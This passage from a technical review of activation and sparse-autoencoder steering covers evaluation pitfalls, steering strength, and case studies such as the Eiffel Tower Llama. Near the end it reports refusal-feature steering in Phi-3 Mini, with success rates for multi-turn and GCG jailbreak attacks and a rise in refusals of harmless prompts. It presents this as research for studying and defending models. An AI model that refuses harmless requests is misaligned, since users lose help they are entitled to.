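or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer can therefore get only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to an answer with full marks for concept and instruction but none for fluency, while the harmonic mean gives it 0.

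The result for a set of answers depends on when the researcher does the averaging. Suppose there are two answers, and only the second is fluent:

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the two harmonic means is 1, but the harmonic mean of the averaged scores in the bottom row (2, 2 and 1) is 1.5. Averaging the scores first never gives a lower result, and it can give a moderate score even when every answer fails. If half the answers are gibberish about the bridge (2, 2, 0) and half are normal answers that don't mention it (0, 2, 2), every answer's harmonic mean is 0, and so is the average. The averaged scores are 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

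Wu and colleagues compute the harmonic mean of each answer's scores, then average across answers, so results from a paper that doesn't state the order of these steps can't be compared with theirs. The type of mean also matters slightly. Macocco and colleagues describe the *AxBench* average as geometric, which would give an answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 a mean of 1.59 instead of 1.5.

Searching for the best steering strength can also inflate the score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate. If 14 strengths were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score would be 0.5 points too high on average. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five to pick the strength and the other five to score it. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) instead takes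 the highest combined score at any strength.

According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the judge receives only the answer for the fluency score, the answer and the request for the instruction score, and the answer and the concept for the concept score. No score measures accuracy, so a fluent, relevant answer full of false claims about a bridge can get full marks.

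Some experiments need changes to these details. Researchers usually cap answer length, so many answers stop mid-sentence. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* rewords the fluency instructions so that the judge ignores this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* leaves out concepts such as punctuation marks, because text that steering has successfully filled with commas looks the same as text that steering has broken.

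A combined score of 0 has two common causes. Either the steering was too weak for the concept to appear, in which case stronger steering may help, or it was so strong that the text became incoherent, in which case stronger steering will make it worse. Readers can tell which happened only if the paper also reports the three separate scores, or labels like those of Fan and colleagues.

### Average effect and reliability

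An average over many prompts doesn't show how consistently a vector works. If steering raises $m$ by 3 on 60% of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average effect is still an increase of 1.4.

Tan and colleagues measured this spread in 2024, on two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions, most of them about a single trait, such as wanting power or being interested in science. For each set they computed a steering vector by subtraction, added it at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the propensity $m$ as the strength increased. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

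$$s = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The slope is positive when the vector pushes the model towards the trait and negative when it pushes the model away. Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each question separately. It varied widely within every set, and in several sets it was negative for almost half the questions.

The spread also matters in a reproduction. Hong found a tiny average shift in Llama and suggested that it hides a stronger rejection of unsafe activities. If so, the shifts for individual activities would show it.

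Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the trait, and likewise Yes or No, so that the vector would not simply represent a letter or a word. Many vectors still worked better when the trait's answer was in one position, so some of the spread they found had nothing to do with the traits. For example, the model was easier to steer towards B in a set about accepting a change of goals and towards A in a set about self-awareness.

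They call this steerability bias. It affects how much steering changes the answer, so subtracting the unsteered result from the steered one doesn't remove it. Subtraction does remove a model's ordinary preference for, say, the first option, because that preference affects both results equally. Researchers reproducing the work can detect steerability bias by asking every question with the options in both orders and reporting the effect for each order separately. In some question sets the two biases explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

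The sets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This is encouraging for reproductions on a different model, although both were chat models tested on multiple-choice questions. Vectors worked less well, on average, after Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steerability with and without these instructions had a correlation of 0.89 in Llama but only 0.69 in Qwen.

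### Predicting reliability from the training activations

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to compute the vector. Braun used the same Llama model and 36 sets of questions, computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers, and tested it on 500 other questions. An answer counted as going the wrong way if $m$ fell at a strength of 1, a simpler test than a negative slope. About a third of the answers went the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

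Each training pair $j$ gives a difference $\Delta_j$ between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_j \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and leave a short vector. The typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable sets. If all the differences in a set had the same length, agreement would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable sets.

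The other measure is separation. Braun projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto the steering direction and compared the distance between their means, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, with their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}.$$

A high $d'$ means the two groups hardly overlap. Sets with higher directional agreement or better separation had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction. These correlations were statistically significant.

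Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and average effect. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so the sets with low agreement also produced weaker steering. But weaker steering in a good direction should not make more answers shift the wrong way, so the link between low agreement and wrong-way shifts is better evidence that the direction itself was poor.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and they produced quite different vectors for the same trait, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The vectors still steered about equally well on average, and 29% to 43% of answers shifted in the wrong direction.

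Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

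Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances across all dimensions. The table gives each predictor's correlation with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
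| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, though the rank correlation was only 0.56. They also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, which suggests that steering often fails because subtraction finds the wrong direction.

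All of this evidence is correlational, and it covers only vectors made by subtraction and tested on multiple-choice questions. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not check fluency, so a high ratio is a reason to expect steering to change the model's choices, but not necessarily to leave its text readable.

Predictors of the steering effect that work on similar tasks can also fail on a wider range. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied a model's output layer to its intermediate activations and measured how often this gave the right answer. Across 24 closely matched families of two-answer questions, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. Across a more varied group of tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

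Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether a free-text answer would be under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered, using activations from its first few tokens. Their classifier scored about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen in training, measured by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1. That is good enough to speed up the search for a steering strength, but not to replace reading the answers.

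### Judge error

An LLM judge's scores contain errors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a check of the *AxBench* judge in which five people each scored 30 steered answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was not very strong. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an agreement of about 0.70 between a judge and one person on 50 answers, and warns that researchers often use the same model to generate text and to grade it.

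Macocco and colleagues compared people's scores with a judge's on about 1,200 answers and calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept score, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction. In 176 cases, people gave 1 for instruction and the judge gave 2. Many of these answers resembled one to the prompt "Explain a belief", in which the model defined the word "belief" instead of explaining a particular one.

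Judges also have trouble scoring text whose fluency is neither good nor terrible. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers diffusion language models, a judge agreed with human raters on 97% of topic labels but only 73% of fluency scores, and 55% when the fluency was middling. This matters for the harmonic mean, since a fluency score of 1 instead of 2 lowers an otherwise perfect answer's overall score from 2 to 1.5.

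For yes-or-no judgements, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's errors from a sample that people have also labelled. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of true cases that the judge catches, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of false cases that it rejects. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a rate of

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

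Suppose 2% of answers are misaligned, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be 6.7%, and most of the flagged answers will be harmless.

Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones removes this error only if the judge is equally accurate on both. It may not be, because steered text is often strange. If a judge wrongly finds the concept in 5% of normal answers and 15% of garbled ones, a vector that merely garbles the text will seem to add the concept to 10% of answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one correction fits every model and shows that a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. For steering, this means people should label samples of both steered and unsteered answers.

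### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts determines how small a difference an experiment can detect. If the researcher runs the same $n$ prompts with and without steering, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts, then detecting an average difference of $\delta$ takes about

$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

prompts. The constant comes from the usual conventions, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for evaluating language models. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.8 for the rubric score and a separate set of prompts for each condition when comparing success rates.

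| Difference to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points on the 0–2 rubric | 21 |
| 0.2 points | 126 |
| 0.1 points | 503 |
| Success rate of 20% against 40% | 79 per condition |
| 20% against 30% | 291 per condition |
| 20% against 25% | 1,091 per condition |

With the five scoring prompts that *AxBench* uses for each concept, the smallest detectable difference would be about 1 point, or half the scale. Averaging over 500 concepts still lets the benchmark compare methods precisely, but its score for any single concept is very noisy. Reproducing one landmark feature therefore requires many more prompts.

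Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, but it only reduces the noise within each prompt. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, retold in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, but those 240 answers give little information about how the effect would vary with other questions. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, all 240 would give only about as much information as 35 answers to separate questions.

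Testing many features or strengths raises the required sample size again, because some will look effective by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculates that 100 paired items can detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations in a single comparison. Correcting for the 666 comparisons in its main ranking raises the smallest detectable difference to 0.48.

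*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that significant results from experiments with too few items are more likely to exaggerate the true effect or get its direction wrong. Anyone reproducing a result from a handful of prompts should therefore plan for a smaller effect than the original paper reported. Halving the expected effect quadruples the number of prompts needed.

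## Adding, clamping and scaling, and how strong to steer

If a researcher reports only that they steered a model "at strength 8", readers can't repeat the experiment. The researcher may have added a vector of length 8 or held a feature's activation at 8. Either could have a slight or overwhelming effect, depending on how large the model's activations already were.

### Three operations

Take one token's residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ and a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$, rescaled to length 1. The feature's activation $f$ is in matching units, so $f\,\mathbf{d}$ is what the feature contributes to the SAE's reconstruction. A researcher can strengthen the feature in three ways:

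- Adding gives $\mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{d}$, which is the same push on every token.
- Clamping to $c$ gives $\mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$, which is just enough to bring the feature's contribution to $c$.
- Scaling gives $\mathbf{x} + k f\,\mathbf{d}$, which is a push in proportion to how active the feature already is.

The table gives their values for $a = c = 8$ and $k = 2$ on two tokens, one where the feature is inactive ($f = 0$) and one where it is active ($f = 3$).

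| Operation | Push when $f = 0$ | Contribution afterwards | Push when $f = 3$ | Contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Clamping | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Scaling | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Scaling with $k = 2$ triples an active feature, because it adds twice the feature's current activation to the original. Scaling leaves an inactive feature inactive, however large $k$ is, so it can't make a model bring up a bridge if the text hasn't activated the bridge feature. It is better suited to finding out what a feature does in texts that already activate it. Setting $k = -1$ removes the feature's contribution, which is the same as clamping the feature to 0.

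Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists scaling among the methods its researchers had not tried. It suggests that adding may produce internal states extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model, and that scaling might avoid this.

Adding and clamping are identical wherever the feature is inactive, which for a landmark feature is almost everywhere in ordinary text. They differ once the steered model starts writing about the landmark, because the feature then activates on its own and adding pushes it higher still.

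The contributions in the table also differ slightly from what the SAE would measure after the edit. If the researcher runs the encoder again on the changed vector, the feature's activation may not be exactly 8, because the encoder's direction for that feature need not match $\mathbf{d}$. The activations of other features with similar directions may also change.

### What researchers mean by "clamping"

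After clamping a feature, Templeton and colleagues put back the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The result is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so everything the SAE failed to capture passes through unchanged. If the researcher leaves out the error, the later layers receive $\mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{e}$ instead. The model then loses the uncaptured part on every token, even where $c = f$ and the clamp does nothing. In Sonnet, the loss could have been as much as 35% of the variance in the activations, and any change in behaviour would have combined the effects of the feature and the loss.

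In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) define clamping with the error as an optional term, which they included when they steered. They also measured how the reconstruction alone affects Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while its accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. Leaving out the error would have done little harm to these scores, but they had chosen the layer whose SAE had by far the lowest training loss, and a worse SAE could do more damage. An experiment that leaves out the error needs both the original model and one that runs on the unsteered reconstruction as baselines.

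Descriptions of the same procedure can also differ. Anthropic says it steered in its 2024 evaluation by "adding a constant" in the feature's direction, and refers readers to Templeton and colleagues for details, but their paper describes clamping. The difference is small for a feature that is rarely active, but matters more for one such as "agreement", which may be active in much of a conversation.

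Another option is to clamp the projection $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d}$, which measures how far the vector points along the feature's direction, instead of the encoder's activation $f$. The projection includes contributions from other features that partly share the direction, and it can be negative, whereas $f$ can't. Clamping a projection of −2 to 8 moves the vector by 10 along the direction, more than adding 8 would.

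Researchers also need to say which tokens they steer. Templeton and colleagues steered every token, including those in the user's question. Anthropic acknowledges that this may alter how the model processes the question, and suggests steering only the answer's tokens.

### Strength relative to the activations

A push of length 8 is large if the activation vector has length 10 and small if it has length 100. A more portable measure is the push divided by the usual length, or norm, of the activations at that layer:

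$$r = \frac{a}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert}.$$

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) measured activation norms in Llama 3.1 8B on the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. They grew roughly in proportion to the layer number, reaching about 15 at layer 15. A steering vector of norm 8 is therefore about half the activation norm at layer 15 but about a quarter at layer 30.

If the push is at right angles to $\mathbf{x}$, the new vector is $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ times as long as $\mathbf{x}$ and points $\arctan r$ away from it. Llama rescales each vector to a standard size before the attention and MLP parts of a layer use it, so a longer push also shrinks the rest of the vector, by the amounts shown in the table.

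| Push relative to norm ($r$) | Change in direction | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 97% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% |
| 3 | 72° | 32% |

At three times the norm, most of what the later layers receive is the steering vector, whatever the user asked.

Few studies report strength this way. Wang and colleagues used 0.4 for GPT-4o, and Sofroniew and colleagues used 0.5 for Claude. Templeton and colleagues instead used multiples of a feature's highest activation, and O'Brien and colleagues used raw activation values. Studies that make vectors by subtraction often use multiples of the vector's natural length, which varies from concept to concept. A reproduction that copies a study's number without converting it may steer many times too strongly or too weakly.

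### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre, of Hugging Face, tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAEs came from the 2025 work on persona features that Vetter and colleagues later built on. Louapre searched Neuronpedia and found Eiffel Tower features in every layer with an SAE, from 3 to 27, then chose the only clear one in layer 15, near the middle of the model. This feature was active on 0.007% of tokens, most strongly at the end of the word "Eiffel", and its highest activation in the training data was 4.77.

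Louapre tried the feature by hand on Neuronpedia and found that the right strength depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt was "Who are you?", the output at strength 8 described the model as a large metal structure, and the output at 11 was gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 11 was about right, and 8 produced at most a slight lean toward French food and culture.

Louapre measured this with the three-score rubric from *AxBench*, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS as the judge. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 instructions, with half set aside for the final test. The first experiment used 50 prompts, with answers of up to 256 tokens, and added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 15.

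| Strength | Relative to norm | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Normal, with no mention of the tower |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | The tower appears, but fluency and relevance fall |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Repetition such as "E E E E E", and the tower disappears |

Most of the change came between strengths 7 and 9. The harmonic mean of the three scores peaked at about 0.45, at strength 8.5 (0.57 times the norm). At that strength, the scores out of 2 were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. An ordinary average would have been highest with no steering, at about 1.33, compared with 1.08 at strength 8.5.

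The curve was noisy even with 50 prompts at each strength, so 8.5 is only an approximate optimum. Still, the result held up on 400 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. The concept score was 1.03, the instruction score 1.35 and the fluency score 0.78, and the harmonic mean was 0.44. On average, 27% of the three-token sequences in an answer were repeats.

These averages make it hard to see how often steering failed. Louapre took the harmonic mean of each answer's scores, then averaged those means across answers. Each harmonic mean is either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored 0 on at least one criterion.

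For comparison, Louapre ran the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model's fluency score was 1.55 and its harmonic mean was 1.67, so at most 17% of its answers can have scored 0 on one or more measures. Prompting is the better choice for anyone who only wants a chatbot that keeps mentioning the Eiffel Tower. But it doesn't test whether the feature represents the tower, because the prompt would work whatever the feature did.

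### Clamping, repetition and extra features

Louapre next clamped the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. The answers mentioned the Eiffel Tower more often, according to both the judge and a count of the word "Eiffel", and the other scores did not get worse. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues had found the opposite for Gemma models. The disagreement could come from the model or the concept. It could also come from the exact operation, since Louapre's article includes code for adding but no formula for clamping.

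Clamping might work better than adding partly because it avoids overshooting. When the model writes "Eiffel", the feature's own activation can approach 4.77, and adding 8.5 would raise it to about 13, well into the range where steady steering produced gibberish. If this were the main benefit, fluency should have improved, but Louapre reports an improvement only in how often the tower appeared.

Louapre suggests instead that clamping may counteract "suppressor" features that work against the concept, and acknowledges that this needs further work. But steering at layer 15 affects only the layers after it, so the activation that the clamp measures there depends only on the text so far. Suppression in the later layers can't change that activation until it changes the words the model writes. And if the clamp used the encoder's activation, which is never negative, it never steered more strongly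 than adding did. A clamp on the projection could have steered more strongly, which might explain why the tower appeared more often.

Repetition was the main cause of poor fluency, so Louapre lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, from 1.0 to 0.5. Louapre also added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. The changes reduced repetition and improved fluency without making the tower less common. Louapre made both at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Wu and colleagues did not use a repetition penalty in *AxBench* because users don't normally set one. A reproduction can reasonably use one if the unsteered model and the controls have the same settings. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of steering could come from the penalty.

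The last attempt used more features, because strengthening only one might leave the model in an unnatural state if Llama represents the tower with several that are normally active together. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Testing every combination of eight strengths would have taken too long, so Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination.

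This also required a way to compare failures, since the harmonic mean is 0 for all of them. For answers with a harmonic mean of 0, Louapre included a small penalty based on

$$|\text{surprise} - 1.2| + 3 \times \text{repetition}.$$

Surprise is how improbable the answer is, per token, under the unsteered model. Repetition is the share of three-token sequences that are repeated. If surprise is very low, the unsteered model would probably have given the same answer, and if it is very high, the answer is probably gibberish.

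Steering with two features (in layers 15 and 19) or with all eight was only slightly better than steering with one. Fluency and relevance improved, but the tower appeared a little less. The features may be redundant, since several of the texts that most activate the layer 15 feature also activate the one in layer 19. The search may also have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy. About 20% of prompts scored 0 on at least one measure. Louapre doesn't say which version of steering this figure refers to, but it must be one of the improved ones, because basic steering failed on at least 56% of prompts.

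Louapre got Llama to describe itself as a large metal structure, and with clamping and better settings, its output mentioned the tower more often and was more readable. These results support the claim that the feature affects what Llama talks about, but they don't show that steering can make Llama focus on the tower as consistently as Golden Gate Claude appeared to focus on the bridge.

### Twice the maximum or ten times?

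The most puzzling difference from Anthropic's experiment is the steering strength that worked. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at 5 to 10 times their highest natural activation, and the Golden Gate feature at 10 times. The same range for Louapre's feature would be 24 to 48, but anything above 20 nearly always produced gibberish. The best value was 8.5, only 1.8 times its highest natural activation. Louapre could not explain the difference. Several explanations are possible, but none has been tested.

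The multiples may not be comparable. The highest activation of Louapre's feature was about 32% of the norm, so ten times that would be more than three times the length of the whole activation vector. If the Golden Gate feature's highest activation was only 6% of the norm in Sonnet, ten times that would be 60%, almost the same relative strength as in Llama. Outsiders can't check this because Templeton and colleagues scaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

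A feature's maximum might be relatively low in Sonnet because Anthropic's SAE had 34 million features, and a larger SAE tends to divide a concept among more of them. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven in the largest. If each contributes only part of the concept, a single feature has to be set far beyond its usual range to have the same effect. This fits the guess by Templeton and colleagues that high values make up for related features that would normally also be active. But if missing features were the whole explanation, adding them should have helped in Llama, and it barely did.

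Sonnet may also have tolerated more steering because it was larger. Experiments on open models suggest that steering degrades larger models less, but they don't show that size alone could explain a fivefold difference.

Louapre may have picked a less suitable feature. Louapre chose it by the text that activates it, not by its effect on the output, and *AxBench* similarly chose features by their labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that responds to the word "primary". At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school", while a feature chosen for its effect on the output produced coherent text. The tokens that Louapre's feature promotes most directly include "lump" and "Vintage", which have no obvious connection with the tower. This is only weak evidence that the feature was less suitable, because a feature in the middle of a model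 can also affect the output through later layers.

Finally, the two projects judged success differently. Templeton and colleagues showed individual transcripts, while Louapre averaged over hundreds of prompts. Sonnet at 10 times the maximum may also have given many poor answers that nobody published.

Researchers could test the first explanation on a single open model by choosing several features whose maximums are different fractions of the norm and finding the best strength for each. If the best strength is always about half the norm, multiples of the maximum are a poor guide. If it is a similar multiple of each feature's maximum, the difference between Llama and Sonnet needs another explanation. Repeating the test on the five sizes of Gemma 3 would show whether model size also matters.

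### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's October 2024 follow-up suggests that steering at 10 times the maximum made even Sonnet less accurate. Anthropic steered with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, all from the same 34-million-feature SAE, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside this range, which was about the same for all 29 features. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, followed a similar pattern. If these strengths are multiples of the maximum, as in the original paper, the Golden Gate clamp was twice the limit.

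*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how steering changes the text. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered examples with both "he" and "she". With a "gender bias awareness" feature at strength 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a comment on nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

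Within the usable range, steering often had the expected effect. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. But features also affected subjects that their labels did not mention. The gender bias feature increased gender bias scores by 10% and age bias scores by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while an immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

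These off-target effects make it risky to treat a feature's label as a description of what it does. Prompting can also cause them. When Durmus gave the model a prompt describing views on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% for "generally pro-abortion rights" to 51% for "generally anti-abortion". Opinions on the two subjects tend to go together in the text that models learn from, so changing one may change the other whatever method the researcher uses. But a "strongly pro-abortion rights" prompt produced 41%, so the share did not simply follow the prompt's political leaning.

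A flat accuracy curve within the usable range is reassuring only if the steering had an effect, since a feature that does nothing at a strength of 5 will also do no harm. Anthropic's results partly support this concern. Most features left accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, largely unchanged, and even the promising "multiple perspectives" feature reduced the overall bias score by only about 3%. But steering did cause a large change in answers about abortion within the range where MMLU accuracy held up. The abortion questions and MMLU are both multiple-choice, though, so they wouldn't show whether the model could still write well.

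### When steering works, does accuracy fall more?

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured the intended effect of steering and its side effects on the same answers. They used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which took a written description of a behaviour, chose several SAE features and set a strength for each. They tried 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or formal, on 171 MMLU questions that the model answered with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, on scales that go up to 5.

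| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Accuracy fell most for the behaviours that steering changed most. Ordinary exam answers are already fairly diplomatic, so steering them towards diplomacy changed little, and the 8B model's accuracy stayed at 61%. Its accuracy fell to 32% when steering made its answers humorous, which they ordinarily are not. This would be expected if steering that does no harm often changes little. But Auto Steer chose the features and strengths separately for each behaviour, so it may have steered more strongly towards humour.

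Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering method, rather than the behaviours themselves, reduced accuracy, because prompting for the same behaviours did not. This is weak evidence, because by their own figures the prompts raised the 70B model's average behaviour score by only 0.02 points, so they hardly tested whether a model can be funny and accurate at once. The objection to Anthropic's usable range applies to these prompts too.

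Some of the lost accuracy may also come from formatting, since Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model didn't put it in the required tag. They found that missing tags usually came with incoherent text. This makes no difference to someone who wants to use the model, but it means a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that steering removed knowledge.

### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

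O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 on 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the results of clamping this feature to 10 and to 12. In the multi-turn attacks, another model gradually leads Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful request over the course of a conversation.

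| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The feature clearly affects refusal. The WildGuard figures may slightly overstate the effect, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature using prompts from the same test set, but the multi-turn attacks provide separate evidence. The side effects grow steeply with strength. Raising the strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by 5 percentage points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points, on a test where guessing would score 25%.

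O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, so excessive caution doesn't explain the lower scores. It did, however, develop a strong preference for answer C. To see whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, they also steered with a feature that made Phi-3 talk about Western philosophy. This sometimes reduced accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strong steering at this layer seems to harm performance whether or not the feature is related to safety.

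The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B at much lower clamp values. With one refusal feature clamped to 2.5, the model refused 80% of harmful WildGuard prompts, up from 60%, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. At 3, accuracy was only 7%. The SAE was on layer 6, where the norm should be about 6 if Louapre's rough rule holds. The useful range would then end at just under half the norm, close to where the Eiffel Tower feature began to break the model. This comparison assumes that both studies measured activations on the same scale, but it shows why a clamp of 12 can't simply be carried over from Phi-3 to Llama.

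Clamping two refusal features at moderate strength worked much better against GCG attacks, which add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request, chosen to stop the model from refusing. Clamping the features to 4 reduced the success rate of attacks designed for Phi-3 from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. Clamping them to 12 reduced GSM8K accuracy to 8%. Combining features can therefore help if each change is small. Louapre's search for the best eight strengths may have been too noisy to find this benefit.

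### Steered summaries

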